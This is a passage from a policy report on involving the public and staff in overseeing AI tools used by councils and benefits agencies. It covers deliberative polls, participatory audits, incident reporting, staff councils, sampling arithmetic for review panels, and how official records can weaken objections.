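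The figure of 89 per cent for human oversight also needs careful interpretation. Nesta presents it as the share of people who think oversight is necessary, but participants were choosing up to three safeguards that mattered most to them. Somebody who left oversight out might still think it essential. One Consult participant worried about this and did not want anyone to conclude that the other measures were unimportant. The figure does show that oversight is a high priority, since only about half would have chosen it if people had picked three of the six safeguards at random. But the option combined a check by the social worker with regular quality checks on a sample of summaries, so the votes do not show which of these people wanted, or how thorough they expected it to be.

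The largest gap is that participants judged whether a tool was acceptable without comparing any summaries with recordings, so their judgement does not show that its outputs are correct. If the makers of two tools both reported serious errors in 2 per cent of summaries, but one was right and the other tool's real rate was 8 per cent, participants would see the same videos and most likely vote the same way. In a council that produces 10,000 summaries a year, the second tool would put serious errors in 600 more people's records.

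Nesta rightly says that public bodies should use the label alongside technical evaluations, but a busy director may remember only that 83 per cent approved. The label's recommendations are more valuable than that figure because they are the conditions on which people gave their approval. A council that adopts the tool but ignores the recommended spot checks cannot claim public support for what it is doing.

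The label lapses if the tool changes significantly, for example if it starts to recommend what care somebody should get, or if the council removes the human check on summaries. This rule is sensible but has two gaps. First, the label would remain valid if a council kept the approval button but gave staff no time to read the drafts, because the check would still exist on paper. Second, a tool can change gradually. Beam has already added a feature that links summaries to council policies and lets social workers refer to them in an assessment. The feature does not recommend care, but it is closer to doing so than a transcript is. Under Nesta's rules, Beam is responsible for starting a new assessment when the changes have gone far enough. An outside body should probably decide when that is.

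### Cambridgeshire residents and six live projects

People in the Nesta pilots were reacting to tools that were already built, whereas residents in Cambridgeshire had a say before the projects were chosen. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, was about to fund researchers and councils to develop tools together. In October 2025 it commissioned Hopkins Van Mil, an agency that runs public discussions, to find out what residents wanted from AI in local government.

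The first phase began online in November, when 95 residents spent five days watching videos, asking questions and responding to five fictional cases, including note-taking in social care and a system for identifying people at risk of homelessness. Two days later, 29 of them met in Cambridge to discuss the issues in more depth. They wanted councils to use AI only where it clearly benefits the public, to have people make the decisions that affect lives, and to put the savings back into services.

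ai@cam published these findings and encouraged applicants for funding to use them. It suggested that applicants consider whether their tool would make recommendations or final decisions, how residents would know about it, how it would work for disabled people and others who face barriers, what it would do to council jobs, and what would happen if it failed or had to be withdrawn. According to the dialogue's final report, *From principles to practice* (2026), the findings also informed the criteria for selecting projects. The residents therefore influenced the choice, but indirectly. ai@cam chose the six projects, and it would take the applications and their scores to show whether any of them won or lost because of what residents had said.

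The project on fly-tipping, or illegally dumped rubbish, shows that a project can only partly reflect what residents prefer. In the first phase, residents loved the idea of cameras on bin lorries that spot potholes. The fly-tipping project, one of six, uses cameras on bin lorries to find dumped rubbish instead. Many participants said that fly-tipping was not a major issue for them, and they hoped the council would move on to potholes later.

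Twenty-six residents returned in May 2026 to discuss the projects. Three of them had previously taken part only online, and the organisers added them to include more people on lower incomes or with experience of social housing. The residents watched videos by the project leads, then spent a day with the leads in person. The meeting was held at that point because the tools were still at an early stage.

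Many of the questions were about the service around the tool. One project, PRISM, combines data on buildings, weather and tenants' circumstances to predict which council homes will need repairs. A resident replied that the council already knew about her freezing house and her windows, which were "the worst they've ever seen", and had done nothing. Others asked how a council that cannot keep up with current repairs would cope with predicted ones as well. For example, if tenants report 110 faults a week and the council fixes 100, its backlog grows by ten a week. If the model adds 20 predicted faults a week, the backlog grows by 30, unless early repairs prevent enough later ones to offset the increase. They may well do so, because a small leak costs less to fix than a rotten floor, but the project would have to show that they do.

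Another project analyses nearly ten years of data from Camden, in London, where people on the housing list bid for available homes. It aims to help applicants see their chances and make fewer hopeless bids. Participants pointed out that if a system penalises people for refusing a home, some will accept an unsuitable one, and the data will then record a bad match as a success. Homeless people found the same kind of faulty proxy in the American housing algorithm. One participant asked why the job needed AI when property websites let people filter a search, and others said that no tool would increase the number of homes.

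They were much happier with MAPLE, which reads the maps in planning applications and matches them to official ones. "This is a data project and not a human project", one said. They still feared for entry-level jobs, and suspected that staff would grow complacent and lose the skill to check the maps. They suggested sending the processed maps back to the residents who had submitted them, since they know the site best and could correct mistakes, and the developers could learn from the corrections. For fly-tipping, several thought that refuse collectors who saw a heap of rubbish could mark the place on the existing camera system, which would avoid many of the problems with privacy and misidentified sofas.

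These are good suggestions, and they came from people who had met the developers and could ask follow-up questions. In their foreword to the final report, ai@cam's leaders say the dialogue "has helped shape" the projects. The pages on each project list the residents' hopes, concerns and recommendations, but not what the project leads changed or why they turned something down. A resident who suggested sending the maps back therefore cannot tell whether anyone will do it. A table with columns for the request, the reply and the change would take very little work to add.

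The organisers are also not fully independent. ai@cam commissioned the dialogue, supplied the introductory speakers and funded the projects, much as Beam supplied the information about Magic Notes. Residents said they valued the university's independence from government and companies, but a university can also favour its own projects. Bringing the same people back gave them a rare chance to see what had happened to their earlier views. One was surprised that the organisers had "listened to our main concerns", because the council seldom seemed to. But by then the group may have known more than other residents and been more sympathetic, so including a few newcomers in each phase would be a useful check.

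### New York City's guidance

None of these three projects creates a routine for a whole city government. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *AI Public Participation & Engagement Guidance* (2025) comes closer by advising every city agency on when and how to involve the public in AI projects. It took effect on 15 December 2025.

Agencies are to judge this mainly by whether a tool could "materially impact" people. A tool does this if its results have an identifiable effect that limits someone's rights, determines what benefits or services they get, changes their risk of harm, or produces or edits information for the public. A score for calls about children would clearly qualify. An AI summary of a care assessment is a harder case, because it only informs the official who decides the hours of care. It should count, since a missing sentence can lead to someone not getting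 the help they need. But that effect is hard to identify in advance, and an agency that wanted to avoid a consultation could argue that the tool only takes notes.

The guidance suggests involving the public throughout a tool's life. People can help define the problem and decide whether AI is a reasonable answer to it, test a model before launch, and later help choose the measures the agency uses to monitor it. The guidance also suggests asking for the public's views on how an agency selects suppliers and what goes into their contracts, which the other projects mostly leave out. For a council that buys its tools, the contract may be the best opportunity for public influence, because once it is signed the council can only ask the supplier for new terms, not require them. The contract can require the supplier to test accuracy with local accents and give residents access to their summaries, and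 it can let the council leave early if the results are poor.

The people a tool may affect include city employees and contractors, even if an agency would not normally call them "the public". The guidance also recommends explaining the technology in plain language, and discusses interpreters, childcare, transport and pay. A pilot fund provides city staff with cash gift cards to give to residents who help improve services. Agencies should tell participants beforehand how the agency will use their views and what is out of scope, and report the findings to them afterwards.

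All of this guidance is advisory. Agencies "should seek to" involve the public "where appropriate", and public engagement is "not necessary or feasible in every case". Some flexibility is reasonable, since a tool such as a spelling checker does not need approval from a residents' panel. But the agency that wants the tool also decides whether its effects are serious enough to consult anyone, and under the guidance it does not have to explain a decision not to. Publishing a short reason each time would make these decisions easier to challenge.

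### Which method suits which tool

The three methods are good at different things, so the choice depends on what the public body can still change.

| Method | Best stage | Tools it suits | What it needs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided discussion inside an agency | When somebody proposes a tool | Risk scores and case selection, where the choice of what to predict matters most | Affected people at the meeting |
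| Deliberative poll on a named tool | After a small trial, before most services buy it | Standard products, such as transcription tools | Independent tests of accuracy |
| Public dialogue tied to live projects | From the funding criteria to the early designs | Tools that councils and researchers develop themselves | A public record of what changed |

An agency considering a score for child protection calls should start with questions like those in the guidebook, because the most serious mistakes will be in what it chooses to predict. A deliberative poll would be a poor substitute, because three and a half hours is little time to learn how such a score works, and a representative sample of 100 people may include hardly any parents whom the agency has investigated. The agency should hold separate sessions for these parents before it hires a developer.

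A council cannot redesign a transcription tool, but it can refuse it or set conditions. It makes sense for councils to share one good poll on such a tool. Nesta paid participants £70 to attend online or £90 in person, so paying 137 people cost roughly £11,000 if half attended each way. Split between 100 councils, that is about £110 each. The staff, videos and software cost more, but a council could hardly run anything comparable on its own.

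For a tool like MAPLE, a meeting with planning staff and a few applicants is probably enough. The Cambridgeshire participants thought low-risk projects like this were a sensible place to start. But public bodies may discuss the easy tools at length because those conversations are pleasant, and buy the difficult ones without any discussion.

The deliberation could also be timed much better than it was for Magic Notes. Five councils could try a new tool for three months under contracts that let them stop, while an outside team compares a sample of its summaries with the recordings. Members of the public and social care users would then discuss the tool and these results before other councils decide whether to buy it. This would delay the other 95 councils by perhaps half a year, and social workers overloaded with paperwork could reasonably resent the wait. But the participants would know how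 often the tool makes mistakes, and most councils could still decide not to buy it.

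## Reviewing outputs together once a tool is in use

A council can discuss a tool carefully and buy it on good terms, then find a year later that the tool, or the way staff use it, has changed. The supplier may have replaced the language model that writes the summaries, a manager may have shortened the template because assessments were running late, and social workers who read every line in the first month may have started to skim because most lines were right. None of these changes involves adopting a new tool, so the reviewers are unlikely to meet again unless the council has planned for it.

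### Oversight of a whole benefits system

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, describe what such a plan could contain for public benefits in the United States. They wrote for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates fighting technology-driven cuts to benefits. They held a workshop with officials, advocates, technical and legal experts, and benefit recipients.

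They want at least three groups to take part. Recipients and their advocates notice things that staff cannot, such as when a system that matches records across databases has attached a stranger's record to a recipient's claim. Caseworkers see the system's decisions every day but usually have little say over how the agency works. Developers know the system but may not know much about benefits. The table shows how the work could be divided.

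| What needs checking | Who does it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | Caseworkers | Time, the original data and a clear rule on how far they may change the result |
| The pattern across decisions | Senior staff | Results for different groups of people, and technical advice independent of the supplier |
| Whether to keep the system | The agency, with a body that recipients can join | Regular public reports, and a way to return to decisions made only by people |
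| A fault that has come to light | The agency | A public notice, and messages to people it may have affected |

If a system keeps underestimating the care that people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should correct the system rather than leave caseworkers to fix its errors one person at a time. Senior staff should also investigate if caseworkers suddenly start overruling the system less often, because the override rate alone cannot show why.

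Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want the recipients' body to have formal powers, ideally to approve or reject a system. Failing that, it should be able to demand information from the agency and its contractors, who otherwise need not answer questions. Members may need someone to explain technical documents, and more than the usual 30 days to comment on a system that took years to build. They should also be paid without losing benefits. Claimants in Britain cannot currently count on keeping their benefits if they are paid for this work.

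Their boldest suggestion is that an agency should consider presuming people are entitled to help when it cannot check the system's decisions in time. The agency would then bear the cost of its backlog, which would give it a reason to employ enough reviewers. But it would also pay some people who were not entitled, and they could end up in debt if it later asked for the money back. The idea suits home care better than cash, because nobody has to return care they have already received, such as help with washing.

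There is little evidence for the framework as a whole. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge a "dearth of research" on what oversight should look like in practice, and say that existing studies do not show which techniques work in benefits. Experiments do support the recommendation that people make their own judgement before seeing an algorithm's advice, because wrong advice then sways them less. A social worker could, for example, write down the three most important points from a visit before she opens the draft.

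### Participatory audits

An algorithm audit involves putting many inputs into a system and studying the outputs. Experts usually carry out these audits, but *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that they often miss serious problems that ordinary users notice soon after launch. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how users who have encountered the same fault compare experiences and reach a shared understanding of what is happening.

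The best-known case is from Twitter, where users noticed in September 2020 that the software that cropped large photos for previews seemed biased towards white faces. They posted tall pictures with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Some swapped the colours of the men's ties to rule that out as the cause, and others tried cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter then ran its own tests, which found a small bias towards white faces, and it stopped cropping most photos automatically.

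The users found the fault and the company's researchers measured it. Both steps were needed because people share the most striking examples, which are poor evidence of how often a fault occurs.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a public body organising an audit like this with the people who use its services. One obstacle is access. Twitter users could upload as many photos as they liked, but a claimant cannot send a benefits agency 200 invented claims to see which it flags. The agency would have to provide a separate copy of the system for testing.

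This would be fairly easy with a transcription tool. Suppose a council invites 12 residents with different accents, including a man who stammers and a woman whose first language is Punjabi. Each records the same five short scripts, which gives 60 recordings. Because the words are the same, a fault that appears for only some speakers probably has to do with their voices. The residents compare the summaries with the scripts, write each failure on a card and sort the cards into groups. These are invented results:

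| Kind of failure | Number | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt names and places | 40 | Little, because a reader would notice |
| Irrelevant details | 20 | A longer record |
| A missing condition, such as "on a good day" | 12 | Too few hours of care |
| "Can't" written as "can" | 3 | Too few hours of care, and nothing to make a reader suspicious |

An engineer who ranked the errors by count would correct the names first. The residents might start with the errors at the bottom of the table, because they know what happens to someone whose record wrongly says she can climb the stairs. If the three worst errors all came from the same speaker, an analyst could then test the tool on 50 more people with her accent.

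The group should agree what it is looking for before it starts. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), participants in audits that users organise themselves may have no explicit or even consistent goal. For this group, a goal of "find errors that could change somebody's care" would be enough.

Who the users are also matters. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study in which teachers in Hawai'i helped design auditing tools, reports that practitioners currently recruit users through crowdworking platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, and that this may not give the most productive results. A crowdworker could spot a misspelt street but is much less likely to know that the word "declined" removes a need from the care plan. Communities can also identify harms specific to their culture that standard tests miss, though how best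 to support them is still an open problem.

### Shared incident reporting

Scripts cannot reproduce everything that goes wrong in real cases. In shared incident reporting, staff and the public report errors as they find them, and a group drawn from both decides what caused each error and how to respond.

Something like this happened unofficially in Arkansas. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Many lost hours, and some of them called Legal Aid of Arkansas, where De Liban was then a lawyer. Any one of these cuts might have been correct under the new rules, but together they were a reason to challenge the system. The calls revealed the pattern, but its cause emerged only during the lawsuit. The software handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which mostly reduced people's hours.

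Aviation has a better procedure. Many American airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program, which lets employees report safety problems, including their own mistakes, usually without punishment unless they broke the rules deliberately. A committee with members from the airline, the regulator and normally the employees' union discusses each report and tries to agree on a response. The committee does not include passengers, so a public service that copied the arrangement would have to add the people it serves.

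A council could adapt it to AI summaries in five steps:

1. A social worker or the person described reports an error on a short form or by phone. People who fear the council can report through a carers' organisation.
2. An official attaches the draft, the approved version, the template and the version of the model.
3. The council corrects the person's record straight away, and reconsiders any decision that relied on it.
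4. Each month, a group of staff, service users and managers looks for the causes of the reports and agrees remedies.
5. The council publishes the faults and remedies without names, and writes to other people the same fault may have affected.

The same error can have several possible causes, so it is worth finding the right one. If summaries keep leaving out the help that relatives give, the template may have no heading for it. Adding one would take a day and achieve more than sending 300 social workers on a proofreading course. A manager who looks at a single report might well choose the course, because the most obvious problem there is that somebody failed to correct the draft.

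Reports cannot show how common errors are, because most people never see their record. Suppose a council produces 10,000 summaries a year and the tool invents a health problem in 20 of them. If people notice a third of these errors and report half of those, the council receives about three reports, which it could dismiss as oddities. But if 85 councils of that size used the tool and shared their reports, they would have about 280.

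A council should expect the number of reports to rise if the scheme works, since people will hear about it and start to trust it. If managers treat the rise as a failure, staff will soon learn not to report. There appears to be no published evaluation of such a scheme, so it is not known whether one would make public services' AI outputs more accurate.

### What joint bodies of staff and management can demand

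Audits and reporting schemes can disappear when a manager loses interest. Bodies in which staff and management meet regularly are harder to drop, especially if staff have legal rights in them. These may be rights to information, to consultation (management must listen) or to consent (management needs the staff side's agreement).

German public employees elect staff councils. In Bavaria, Article 75a of the state's staff representation law (Freistaat Bayern, *BayPVG*) gives these councils a right of co-determination over equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, and over automated personnel administration. This means management needs the council's consent, and disputes normally go to a conciliation board. The right covers substantial changes to a system as well as its introduction, so a major update could require the council's consent again.

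But the right depends on how the system affects staff. A risk score could determine which families receive a visit without giving the staff council a right to consent under this article. A transcription tool might require the council's consent because it logs how quickly each social worker approves a draft. Details of the software can also matter. VG Ansbach's *Mitbestimmung der Personalvertretung bei Einführung einer EDV-basierten Befragungstätigkeit der Beschäftigten* (2021), which applied an older federal law, held that a program did not count as monitoring equipment when all employees used the same login.

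Some German states are making agreements specifically about AI. According to Bremen's joint staff council, the agreement there allows AI only where people can control it and make the final decision (Gesamtpersonalrat Bremen, 2026). The state must involve staff councils early and fully in decisions about using AI, and may not use it to monitor employees' performance or conduct. Gesamtpersonalrat Bremen's *Rundschreiben Nr. 12* (2026) describes this as the first such agreement in any German state. Berlin's main staff council has been negotiating one since 2025 (HPR Berlin, *HPR aktuell*, 2026).

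Staff can also review outputs regularly without having a special right to do so. In the northern German town of Norderstedt, employees check the municipal chatbot's answers. Weißenfels (2025) presents this in his slides, *Nordi*, as a way of valuing their expertise, but he works for the town and the slides are not an evaluation.

In Wales, the Workforce Partnership Council of unions, public employers and the Welsh Government agreed guidance on AI, published in December 2024 (Welsh Government, 2024). The current version, *Managing technology that manages people* (Welsh Government, 2025), describes ongoing review in more detail than the German documents. Under this guidance, employers and unions should agree on an audit method before anyone uses a system. The audit should assess, among other things, whether the system does what it should, how it affects the work and whether unplanned risks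 have appeared. Workplace representatives should have periodic access to the system and be able to examine decisions made with it. Staff should be able to raise concerns without suffering for it, and employers must be open to pausing or stopping the system.

*Guidance on using AI and algorithmic management in the Welsh public sector* applies only to systems that help to manage workers, such as one that draws up rotas. It would not cover a tool that summarises care assessments unless managers also used its data on staff. Williams writes in the guidance that unions and public bodies have a mandate to adapt it, so a council could use the same audit questions for tools that assess the public. Public bodies throughout the devolved sector should follow the guidance, but it gives unions no veto.

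A joint group of employees and managers in Pennsylvania deals with generative AI in staff's own work. Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections* explains that the state signed a binding agreement in March 2025 with a local branch of the Service Employees International Union, which represents nearly 10,000 state employees. The agreement created the Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group, made up of union-represented employees and managers from the Department of Human Services, which runs benefits.

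Accounts differ on how much power the group has. Miller and Conti-Cook, who advised the union, call it a "worker board that will oversee implementation" in *Bargaining Victory* (2025). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania expected it to "continue evaluating AI use cases". Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025) describes a group that takes feedback from employees and keeps in touch with the official responsible for new technology. None of these accounts mentions a right to refuse a tool.

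The group has had some influence. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*, it meets regularly and has discussed how AI could help caseworkers. The state used members' ideas to improve COMPASS, its benefits website, partly to reduce errors in food assistance. But the document gives no figures for what these improvements achieved, and no example of the group finding a faulty output or stopping a tool.

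One of the state's newer tools would be a good subject for joint review. Since October 2025, software has scanned nearly 400,000 documents that people uploaded for the Department of Human Services and flagged about 30 per cent, or roughly 120,000, as blurred, irrelevant or otherwise likely to cause delay. If 5 per cent of those flags are wrong, up to 6,000 people may have tried to replace a document that was already acceptable. Caseworkers could check a sample of flags fairly quickly, but they would have to ask claimants what they did after receiving a flag.

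The agreement also promises that workers will review the outputs of generative AI for accuracy and fairness. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma asks whether these reviewers have enough training to catch errors that are not obvious. Steve Catanese, the union's president, does not think the protections are guaranteed forever, but he thinks they are more than almost any other public employees in the country have.

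| Body | Information | Consultation | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian staff councils | On studies of the organisation that precede a measure | Must discuss the results of these studies | For systems that monitor staff or automate personnel administration |
| Bremen staff councils | Early and full involvement | Early and full involvement | Existing rights of co-determination continue |
| Welsh unions | Periodic access to systems and decisions | Before purchase and during use | Agree how to audit the system, but cannot veto it |
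| Pennsylvania's group | Not specified in public accounts | Regular meetings | None mentioned in public accounts |

These bodies represent staff, and none has seats for affected people. ISEA (2026), an American education union, has drafted model contract wording for a committee that would include them. The employer and the union would have equal numbers of seats, and each would appoint parents and other community members. The committee would meet at least quarterly. The wording leaves the number of parents blank, so an employer could propose including only one. It is a template, and there is no record yet of how such a committee works.

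### A monthly panel on care summaries

The following panel and figures are hypothetical. The panel brings staff and affected people together to review AI summaries of care assessments in a council that produces 10,000 a year, or about 830 a month.

Each month, an analyst draws 50 summaries at random. She adds the month's complaints and ten drafts that social workers rejected. The rejected drafts may be among the tool's worst outputs, but they never enter anyone's record, so the council would otherwise learn nothing from them. She keeps the three groups separate. If she finds serious errors in four of the 50 random summaries and in nine of the 12 summaries that drew complaints, the best estimate of the tool's error rate is 8 per cent. Combining those two groups would give 21 per cent, but that figure depends on how many complaints are included.

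Someone outside the care team then asks each person for permission to use the recording and summary. This happens after the council has decided on the person's care, so that nobody has to wonder whether refusing will reduce their care hours. If 60 per cent agree, the analyst needs to draw about 84 names to get 50. Those who refuse may have had worse experiences than those who agree, so the panel should know how many refused and whether some groups refused more often than others. The council also has to keep the chosen recordings until the review is over, which may mean suspending a 30-day deletion rule for them.

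A recording made in someone's home contains private information that a neighbour on the panel should not hear. Each person therefore listens only to their own recording, with a relative, advocate or interpreter if they want one. A social worker from another team listens to it separately. If other people speak on the recording, the council needs their permission too. The full panel of eight affected people and four frontline staff sees short extracts with identifying details removed, and only if the person agrees.

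The person and the social worker mark errors without seeing each other's marks. For each error, they note whether the summary is wrong, misleading, incomplete or invented, and whether it could change the person's care. The form has a space for anything the recording could not capture, such as trembling hands. Nobody waits for the panel to meet before correcting a mistake in a record.

Comparing the two sets of marks also helps to estimate how many errors both groups missed. Suppose the social workers mark 30 errors in the 50 summaries, the people described mark 24, and 16 errors are on both lists. Together they have found 38 different errors. The people described caught 16 of the social workers' 30, or 53 per cent. If they caught the same share of all errors, their 24 would be 53 per cent of a total of about 45. Both groups may therefore have missed about seven errors.

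Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the second reader is just as likely to notice an error the first reader missed as one the first reader caught. In practice, both will notice errors such as a wrong date, which makes the estimate too low. If they are good at noticing different kinds of error, the estimate will be too high. The panel should treat the figure of seven as a rough warning.

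The panel spends its meeting on the 22 errors that only one side marked. One man has marked "sleeps well" in his summary as misleading, because he said that he sleeps well when his wife turns him over twice a night. The social worker had not marked it. The panel agrees with him, looks for other summaries that leave out what partners do at night, and finds four. A woman objects to "has capacity to decide about her care" in hers because it sounds as though somebody had doubted it. A social worker explains that the phrase protects her right to refuse help. The panel doesn't count the phrase as an error, but suggests plainer wording.

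Afterwards each member privately records how serious each problem is. The findings go to a named director, who has 20 working days to say what she will change and by when, or why she won't. The panel begins its next meeting with her reply.

The panel removes social workers' names before it discusses anything. If the names stayed in, staff would have reason to see the panel as a way of monitoring them, and a German staff council might be able to claim co-determination rights over the panel's own database.

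This would cost more than a panel that meets four times a year. If recordings last half an hour, each social worker needs about 45 minutes per summary, which costs £1,125 a month at £30 an hour. Paying each of the 50 people £20 adds £1,000 a month. A monthly half-day meeting costs £2,050, using the earlier budget's rates for fees, travel, interpreters, staff time and a facilitator. With £5,000 a year for an official to follow up, the total is £55,100 a year, or about £5.50 for every summary the council produces. If the tool saves an hour of writing per summary, worth £30 of staff time, the panel costs less than a fifth of that saving. But the saving is in staff time and much of the panel's cost is in cash, so a council with a tight budget might hold the panel every three months instead.

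### What a sample of 50 can find

If an error occurs in a share *p* of all summaries, the chance that one random summary does not contain it is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *n* summaries contains it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an error occurs in 2 per cent of summaries, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes it at least once is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. If it occurs in 0.2 per cent, the chance is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 10 per cent. The table also shows the chances for larger samples.

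| How often the error occurs | 50 summaries | 150 summaries | 600 summaries (a year of panels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2% of summaries | 64% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| In 0.2% of summaries | 10% | 26% | 70% |

The panel is therefore likely to find a common error within two or three months. It could easily miss a rare one for a year, even though an error in 0.2 per cent of summaries would affect 20 of the council's residents in that time. The panel would have to read about 1,500 summaries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such an error at least once. That would take two and a half years, and the supplier would probably have changed the model by then.

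These figures also assume that readers notice every error in the sample. If errors occur in 2 per cent of outputs and readers notice only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50 falls from 64 to 39 per cent.

If the panel finds no serious errors in 50 summaries, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be almost 6 per cent, or nearly 600 summaries a year. A director who then told residents that the panel had found the tool safe would be claiming far more than the sample supports.

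Random samples are the right way to estimate how common ordinary errors are, but to find rare, serious errors, the council needs to look where they are likely to be. For example, if a tool invents suicidal thoughts, they will appear in the summary, so staff can search the summaries for words related to suicide. The search might pick out 5 per cent of summaries, or about 42 a month, and staff could check each one against the recording. This would find errors that random samples would nearly always miss. To find cases where someone spoke of suicide and the summary left it out, the council would also need to search the transcripts.

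Other summaries are worth checking because of their consequences, such as those the council relied on to refuse or reduce care. Complaints and incident reports can reveal errors that nobody thought to search for. Councils can also pool their samples. If 30 councils with the same tool each review 50 summaries in one month, they review 1,500 in total. This gives them a 95 per cent chance of finding the rare error, which one council working at that rate would take two and a half years to reach.

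When the supplier changes the model, it is better to test both versions on the same set of scripted recordings, such as those from the residents' audit, than to compare the panel's results from before and after. A rise from two serious errors in 50 one month to five in 50 the next could easily be chance. With the same recordings, any new failure comes from the new version or from random variation in what the tool writes, and running each recording several times would help to tell these apart.

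### Whether a panel would reduce errors

There is no good evidence yet that regular joint review makes outputs more accurate or prevents harm. Research on user audits shows that they can find faults, and the joint bodies in Germany, Wales and Pennsylvania show that employers will agree to talk, but neither shows that a council with a panel would have fewer wrong records than one without. A panel might even do harm if social workers checked their drafts less carefully because they expected the panel to catch mistakes.

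A group of councils could test whether panels reduce serious errors by starting them at different times. For the first six months, only half of the teams would have a panel. Independent readers would compare approved summaries from both halves with the recordings, without knowing which team each summary came from. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 8 to 5 per cent, they would need to read about 1,050 summaries from each half. At 45 minutes each, that is nearly 1,600 hours, or about £47,000 of staff time. This is too much for one council, but 30 councils sharing the cost would pay about £1,600 each.

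## Whether a review can change the decision

A panel can find a serious fault in a council's AI summaries and still depend on a director to correct it. If she refuses every month to change anything, nobody's record will improve, even though the panel has done its job. Its members might then ask for more power, which the council might hesitate to give them.

### Five degrees of authority

Reviewers may have anything from a chance to speak to the power to stop a tool. The table shows five degrees of authority that a council could give a panel.

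| Degree | What the panel can do | What the council can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | Give its opinion before the decision | Ignore the opinion without comment |
| Being answered with reasons | Demand a written reply to each recommendation | Reject them all, provided it explains why |
| Delaying | Hold up a purchase or an update for a fixed period | Go ahead unchanged when the period ends |
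| Requiring changes | Set conditions, such as keeping recordings for longer | Use the tool on those conditions or not at all |
| Refusing | Stop the tool | Make a different proposal |

The same person can have much more authority in one kind of review than in another. A social worker can reject a draft summary but may have no right to be heard on whether the council should buy the AI tool. When a benefits agency promises that its staff make every final decision, claimants still do not know who could stop the agency from using the model that selected them.

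A review's influence also depends on more than its formal powers. A panel with no right to a reply may get one if a journalist is in the room, and a right to refuse is of little use to people who learn about a tool a year after it started. The power to delay can matter because three months may be long enough for a supplier's discount to expire or for voters to elect a new council. But delay can also waste staff time. If a council produces 10,000 summaries a year and the tool saves an hour on each, a three-month delay loses about 2,500 hours. A panel should therefore have to give reasons before it delays anything.

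Scales like this one go back to Sherry Arnstein's "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", published in the United States in 1969. Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and she classed consultation as a form of tokenism. Pandey and Saxena describe the ladder as a political document from the time of urban renewal and the civil rights movement. In their reading, people reach the top rung only if their authority does not depend on the institution they are dealing with. A ladder suggests that higher is always better, which is doubtful for small matters such as the headings in a template, where nobody needs a veto.

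### How a record can weaken an objection

People who have only a right to be heard depend on what officials write down. Pandey and Saxena argue that these records tend to keep the comments an agency can easily use and lose the ones that would limit what it can do. They call this the "legibility trap", taking the word "legibility" from James Scott, who studied how states simplify society into standard categories to administer it.

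An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it records what it can count or sort, such as attendance and common themes. It usually chooses the categories before anyone has spoken. Suppose a council's form for comments on AI summaries has three headings: accuracy, privacy and accessibility. A carer says that the council should not use the tool at all while it is cutting people's hours. The official taking notes has nowhere to put this, so she writes "concerns about use of summaries" under accuracy. The director then pays for better speech recognition and reports in good faith that she acted on the feedback, although the record does not show that the carer opposed using the tool.

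To look for this pattern, Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents, eight about Allegheny County's tool for screening child protection calls and seven each about police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. Most are official, such as contracts, policies, evaluations and ordinances, but they also include documents from community groups, a news report and material from a lawsuit. Both researchers read all of them and recorded five things:

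- whether affected people appear as speakers, as a statistic or not at all;
- which words describe what they contributed;
- which words justify the decision;
- where in the document their views appear;
- what they said elsewhere that the document leaves out.

### Allegheny County's "community"

In a 2019 FAQ, Allegheny County wrote that community engagement had been "a priority for the County throughout the project". It counted six meetings about the tool, including three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". According to an evaluation of the process, the people involved were agency staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that described the families in the data as participants.

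The record of what people discussed is also narrow. At community meetings, presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already held. This answers a concern about new data collection, but not the objection of a parent who thinks being poor should not raise her family's score. The outside experts who reviewed the tool's ethics did not address that objection either. They found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument. If accuracy is the only test, her objection fails unless she can show that poverty predicts badly.

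This evidence is limited because the documents show only whom the county named, which may not be everyone who came, and the advocacy groups may have spoken for some families. Pandey and Saxena also take the objection about poverty from workshops that other researchers reported on in 2019, three years after the tool's launch. The county could not have cited those workshops when it designed the tool, but it could have responded to them in its 2024 evaluation.

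### Detroit's facial recognition contract

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 without asking the public or getting the city council's approval. Civil rights groups campaigned against it for years and spoke at several council hearings. On 29 September 2020 the council voted to extend the contract anyway.

At that meeting Tawana Petty, one of the campaigners, said that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a claim about racial injustice as a preference that other people's preference for safety could outweigh.

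This is a little hard on the council, because victims of crime are also affected people, and elected politicians have to choose between residents who want opposite things. But according to this account, nobody answered Petty's point about why a majority-Black city should accept what other cities had rejected. A duty to reply would have required the council to answer it, even if the vote had gone the same way.

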